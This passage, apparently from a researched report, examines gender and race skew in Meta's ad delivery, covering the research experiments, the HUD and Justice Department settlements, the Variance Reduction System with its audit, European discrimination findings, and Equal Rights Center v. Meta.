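Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared Lookalike Audience with Special Ad Audience, which does not use gender as an input, and found that removing gender reduced the skew only a little. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men, had each tool build an audience from each list, and ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to every audience. When the list contained only women, the people who saw the ad were 96.1 percent female with Lookalike Audience and 91.2 percent female with Special Ad Audience. When it contained only men, they were over 99 percent male and over 95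 percent male, respectively.

The software could do this because other information indicates gender. If most people on a list follow similar pages and click on similar ads, the tool will look for others who do the same, and most of them will be of the same sex. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly. They also tested race, but they knew the race of only a small part of each audience and called those results suggestive.

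They then tested how an employer might look for people like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated more than 12 million possible email addresses ending in "@fb.com," of which about 11,000 matched real accounts, and built a Special Ad Audience from those. Of the people their job ad reached, 88 percent were men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second.

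The ACLU had compared Lookalike Audience to word-of-mouth hiring, and the comparison fits the revised tool even better. The tool no longer used gender as an input, but it still found mostly men for a mostly male company. Removing gender from the ad delivery system's inputs would probably also leave much of the skew in place.

### Complaints about real job ads

Researchers wrote and paid for the ads in all these experiments, so the results don't show how often real employers' ads go mostly to one sex. Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organization for female truck drivers, addressed that question in a charge it filed against Meta with the EEOC on December 1, 2022. The group alleged a pattern of sex and age discrimination in Facebook job advertising and asked the agency to investigate thoroughly.

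By then employers could no longer exclude women with the gender menu, so any skew in who saw their ads had another cause. But real ads are harder to interpret than experimental ones. An employer might have had a small budget, used a picture of a male driver, or uploaded a list of contacts who were mostly men. Without a second ad running alongside for comparison, researchers can't tell how much of the gap between men and women came from Facebook's predictions.

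Meta has publicly answered this kind of criticism by citing its targeting rules. Asked for comment after the federal housing case settled, a spokesperson said, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender," according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The company added that it was working with academics and human rights groups on algorithmic fairness. Meta does have that targeting rule, but the truckers were complaining about how ads were delivered. The EEOC does not appear to have announced a finding on their charge.

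European complainants have got further. Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, placed ads for real jobs in the Netherlands, France and four other countries, CNN reported. Men received 90.9 percent of the showings of ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women received 78.6 percent of those for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to results from 2022 and 2023 cited by MediaLaws. In 2023, Global Witness and two women's rights groups, Bureau Clara Wichmann and Fondation des Femmes, complained to the human rights agencies and data protection authorities of France and the Netherlands, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

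On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had committed indirect sex discrimination, a European concept close to disparate impact. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute decided that showing job ads on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law. It accepted the Global Witness research as enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute. MediaLaws reported that Meta acknowledged its algorithm can use gender data but did not disprove that this could promote stereotypes. The institute said Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

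This approach avoids much of the difficulty the American researchers faced. Working from outside the company, they had to rule out price, targeting and qualifications one at a time, with a few thousand dollars' worth of ads. The Dutch institute asked the company, which runs the ad auction, to account for the result.

Later in 2025, France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, also found indirect sex discrimination. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported that the Dutch institute had "ordered" Meta to change its algorithm, but neither body's decision is legally binding.

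## Correcting ad delivery: the federal housing case, Meta's system and its tests

On March 28, 2019, nine days after Facebook settled with the ACLU and the other groups, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act. Much of the charge was about targeting options that Facebook had just agreed to remove. But HUD also objected to how Facebook delivered ads, which the settlement had only required the company to study.

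### The federal housing case

HUD alleged that when Facebook decides which eligible users will see a housing ad, it considers their sex and close proxies for other protected traits, such as the pages they visit and where they go during the day. HUD also blamed Facebook's prices, quoting an old help page where Facebook told advertisers it would automatically spend more of their budget on men if there were "more and cheaper opportunities among men than women." Lambrecht and Tucker inferred the same effect from suggested bids.

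According to HUD, advertisers couldn't fix the problem themselves. If a landlord noticed that few women were seeing an ad and aimed another one at women, Facebook still would not show the new ad to women it expected to ignore it.

Facebook's complaint that HUD had no evidence is not very persuasive, because the company held the best evidence. A spokesperson told ProPublica that Facebook had declined, on privacy grounds, to give HUD data on who was actually seeing ads. But HUD's account was thin. It described housing ads whose audiences were nearly all men or nearly all women, without identifying the ads or showing how much of the imbalance came from delivery.

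In an ACLU statement (2019), Galen Sherwin welcomed HUD's attention to "tools and algorithms that skew the audiences who receive ads." She expected the settlement to end many of the practices described in the charge, but said there was "more work to be done" and urged HUD to investigate other ad platforms.

Three years later, on June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement the same day. This was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to its *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed, Reuters reported in *Meta Settles Lawsuit over Discrimination in Housing Advertising Tool* (2022).

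The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the settlement also required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system that would make the audience that saw these ads more like the audience eligible to see them. Meta also dropped Special Ad Audience for job and credit ads.

The two sides had not yet agreed on how well the new system had to work. Under the text published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2022), the agreement would become void if they did not settle on targets by the end of 2022. They agreed on targets on January 9, 2023, after a short extension, and Meta came under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

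### How the Variance Reduction System works

While an ad is running, the Variance Reduction System (VRS) repeatedly compares the people who could have seen it with the people who are seeing it. It then changes Meta's bids to make the two groups more alike. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps, based on Meta's technical papers and the settlement documents.

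VRS first calculates the eligible ratio. It counts all the ad impressions received by people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, then works out each group's share. People who see more ads therefore count for more. If an audience has 500 men and 500 women, but each woman saw twice as many ads as each man, the eligible ratio is one-third men and two-thirds women.

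The delivery ratio is each group's share of this particular ad's impressions. VRS then calculates the variance, adding up the gaps for all the groups and halving the total:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio for an apartment ad is 50 percent men and 50 percent women, and Meta has shown the ad 400 times to men and 600 times to women. Each group's share of the 1,000 impressions is 10 percentage points away from its eligible ratio, so the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10 percent. To match the eligible ratio, Meta would have had to show 100 of those impressions to men instead of women. The formula halves the sum to avoid counting those 100 impressions twice.

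For race, VRS uses the same formula with four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta estimates each user's race from surname and zip code, and assigns the user to the most likely group if the probability for that group is at least 50 percent. The method will sometimes misclassify users, such as members of a Black family with a common surname in a mostly white suburb.

Finally, VRS adjusts the bids. In the forklift example, the warehouse's ad was worth 2 cents when shown to the man and 1 cent when shown to the woman, while the shoe ad was worth 1.5 cents for either. VRS could multiply the warehouse's bid for the woman by 1.6, so that the forklift ad would be worth 1.6 cents and win her slot. Or it could multiply the bid for the man by 0.7, so that the ad would be worth 1.4 cents and lose his slot. Over many auctions, either change would make the audience more even, but the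 second would do so by showing the job to fewer men.

The software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the user's sex or race. It gets a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, and has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. Special Ad Audience failed to remove skew because what people do on Facebook reveals a lot about their demographics, and this software presumably works for the same reason.

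In its papers, Meta defends parts of this design on privacy grounds. It adds random noise to its impression counts and says this keeps anyone from working out individual users' estimated race. Imana and colleagues find the reasoning unclear, since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate with a public method. Meta has not disclosed how much noise it adds, which makes its results harder to check.

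When Meta launched VRS for housing ads in January 2023, Roy Austin Jr., its vice president of civil rights, said the system would "help advance the equitable distribution of ads," according to TipRanks. He also promised to extend it to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. In 2022 Meta had said it wanted an ad's audience to match the eligible population by age too, RTTNews reported, but the settlement's targets cover only sex and estimated race. Age is protected under job discrimination law but not under the Fair Housing Act.

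### The targets and the reviewer

Meta didn't have to keep the variance low for every ad. The two sides' letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), gives coverage targets, meaning the share of housing ads that had to stay within a given variance. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. The first and last were:

| Variance limit | Ads with over 1,000 impressions, April 2023 | Same, December 2023 | Ads with at least 300 impressions, April 2023 | Same, December 2023 |
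|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 68.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% | 56.8% |

Even at the end of 2023, the targets allowed nearly one in five of the larger housing ads to have a racial variance above 10 percent, and they set no upper limit on the variance for those ads.

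Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes the firm as independent and entitled to any information it needs. Imana and colleagues are more critical of the arrangement. Meta proposed the reviewer and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse totals for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage from them. It runs no test ads and has no access to Meta's internal data, so it can more easily catch arithmetic mistakes than errors in the totals Meta sends.

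### An outside test

Imana and colleagues ran their own test by placing the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without. They turned VRS on by labeling an ad as housing. None of the ads was actually about housing, since leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. They used six ads that might skew by race or sex: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. With three audiences per ad and separate tests for race and sex, they had 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with an audience list of 30,000 North Carolina voters split evenly by race and sex.

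In all 18 race tests, the racial variance was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it. With VRS, it was below 5 percent in 15 of those tests. The system had less to correct for sex, because the variance was already under 5 percent in 15 of the 18 sex tests without VRS.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that had VRS on. This is somewhat circular, because it guarantees that those ads will look close to the benchmark on average. But the researchers also estimated the ratios from how many people on their lists had Facebook accounts. This gave 43 percent Black, close to the 42 percent from the first method. The finding that VRS reduces racial variance in ads labeled as housing is therefore fairly solid.

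With VRS on, ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02 percent. A landlord who would otherwise have reached 1,000 people for $20 would reach about 900. Each pair ran on two different sets of voters, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the gap in any one pair, but probably not a pattern across 36 pairs.

The results were worse for job and credit ads. The researchers ran the hair-product ad again, labeled first as employment and then as credit, with three audiences each. With the housing label, about 43 to 44 percent of impressions went to Black users. With the employment and credit labels, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent with no label, and the variance stayed above 10 percent.

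This is the study's only direct evidence on how VRS treats job ads, and it comes from a single ad that wasn't for a job. The comparison also covered only race, so it doesn't show whether VRS would deliver the forklift manager's ad to more women. Still, because Meta has published no targets for job and credit ads, it could run a much weaker version of VRS on them without breaking any commitment to the court.

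### Gaps in the settlement's terms

Some of the problems come from the settlement itself, which measures impressions instead of reach, so Meta could meet the targets by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Half the impressions go to each sex, and if the eligible audience is also evenly split, the variance is zero.

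Every ad also counts equally toward the coverage targets, however many impressions it gets, so Meta could leave the biggest ads uncorrected and still comply. To estimate how much this might matter, the researchers examined 32,867 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes figures. Leaving out the largest 19 percent of these ads, as the 81 percent target for race would allow, would exempt 78.9 percent of their impressions. Housing ads may be distributed differently, and the researchers offer no evidence that Meta actually exempts large ones. Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

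The settlement also didn't rule out what researchers call leveling down, which means making two groups more equal by giving the better-off group less. VRS would do this by lowering the bid for the man near Columbus. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad when VRS was on, whether the groups were Black and white users or women and men. Imana and colleagues recommend requiring Meta to deliver at least as many impressions with VRS as without it, or to bear part of the cost.

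### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with VRS, so they cost less per person. At least for these ads, the result undercuts HUD's claim that Facebook won't deliver an ad to a group it expects to be uninterested.

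Employers can't split a job ad's budget between groups themselves, because Meta requires every job ad to target all genders. Meta would have to split it for them, using its own estimates of race. It would then be setting spending explicitly by race and sex, which might itself invite a legal challenge, even if every group got an equal share.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports a real-world trial of budget splitting on Google Search. The researchers worked with a state agency advertising a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted men and women to see its ads equally often, but Google labels the sex of some users "unknown," and separate ads for men and women would miss them. The researchers therefore ran some ads for one sex only and others for one sex plus the unknown users, over six weeks in January and February 2025.

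The results were modest. In the agency's original campaign to get as many clicks as possible, men received 55.0 percent of the impressions that went to users whose sex was known. That share was 52.2 percent with the single-sex ads and 54.7 percent with the ads that included users of unknown sex, which was not a statistically significant change. In a second campaign, which had started close to even at 48.6 percent men, the single-sex ads raised men's share to 52.6 percent.

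With the single-sex ads in the first campaign, the agency spent almost exactly the same amount on each sex, but women cost more to reach, so the ads got fewer impressions among them. An advertiser who wants an equal audience has to keep adjusting the split. Both kinds of split ads also cost more per impression than the original campaign, though some of the difference in the Google trial may reflect the time of year, since the original campaign ran from April to November 2024. Imana and colleagues had found budget splitting cheaper than VRS, but they compared it only with VRS, so their finding doesn't show that splitting adds no cost.

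### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

While researchers debated how to correct ad delivery, courts still had to decide whether Meta was liable for it. On February 11, 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the city's Superior Court. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately shows for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had found a similar pattern in experiments published in 2024. VRS doesn't cover college ads.

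The group sued under D.C.'s Human Rights Act rather than federal law. The Act guarantees people "full and equal enjoyment" of services regardless of race, and the group argued that delivering personalized ads is a service Meta provides to its users. It also accused Meta of deceiving consumers by telling them it chose ads for relevance, without disclosing that it steered college ads partly by race.

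Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the group should have sued under a separate clause on discriminatory ads. That clause covers ads indicating that a business will refuse someone service, and nobody claimed that the college ads did that. Meta also argued that the group hadn't shown intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact, and that Section 230 protected the company because advertisers had supplied the ads.

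Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all of these arguments on July 24, 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She wrote that the clause on ads didn't apply because the group was complaining about who saw the ads, not what they indicated. On Section 230, she followed a colleague's 2024 ruling in another case against Meta, which limited immunity to harms that originate in particular third-party content. The alleged harm here came from Meta's steering. She also rejected the argument that Meta should be immune simply because it would have nothing to steer without the advertisers' content.

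Her reasoning on Section 230 is easier to accept for delivery than for targeting. In the disputes over age and gender menus, Facebook could point to an advertiser who had chosen to exclude people. Here the advertisers made no such choice, and Meta alone decided which eligible users saw their ads. But Williams had to assume that the group's allegations were true, and her ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. She also said little about what might justify a lopsided audience. Meta may still argue that predicting what people will click on is a legitimate reason for one, and the group would then face much the same question about users' interest that has complicated the research on job ads.

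The judge ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025, and ordered both sides to propose a schedule by September 2. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing, and no later ruling appears to have been reported.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

An article from Brookings, a think tank, presented the case as a model for using local law while the federal government was "abandoning civil rights protections." In April 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, including under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close charges based on disparate impact.

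These decisions matter a great deal for ad delivery because an employer who leaves the gender setting on "All" hasn't chosen anyone by sex, and Meta can say that its software only predicts interest. They make an EEOC finding on the truckers' 2022 charge less likely. But an executive order can't repeal a law, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII in court. A future federal case might avoid relying on disparate impact by alleging disparate treatment. In the 2022 housing case, the Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits themselves.

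Court oversight of VRS was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system kept running after that. The Justice Department's page on the case was last updated in January 2025 and lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from the end of 2024. Advertisers would have trouble noticing if Meta had turned VRS off, because Meta never told them how the system changed their bids.
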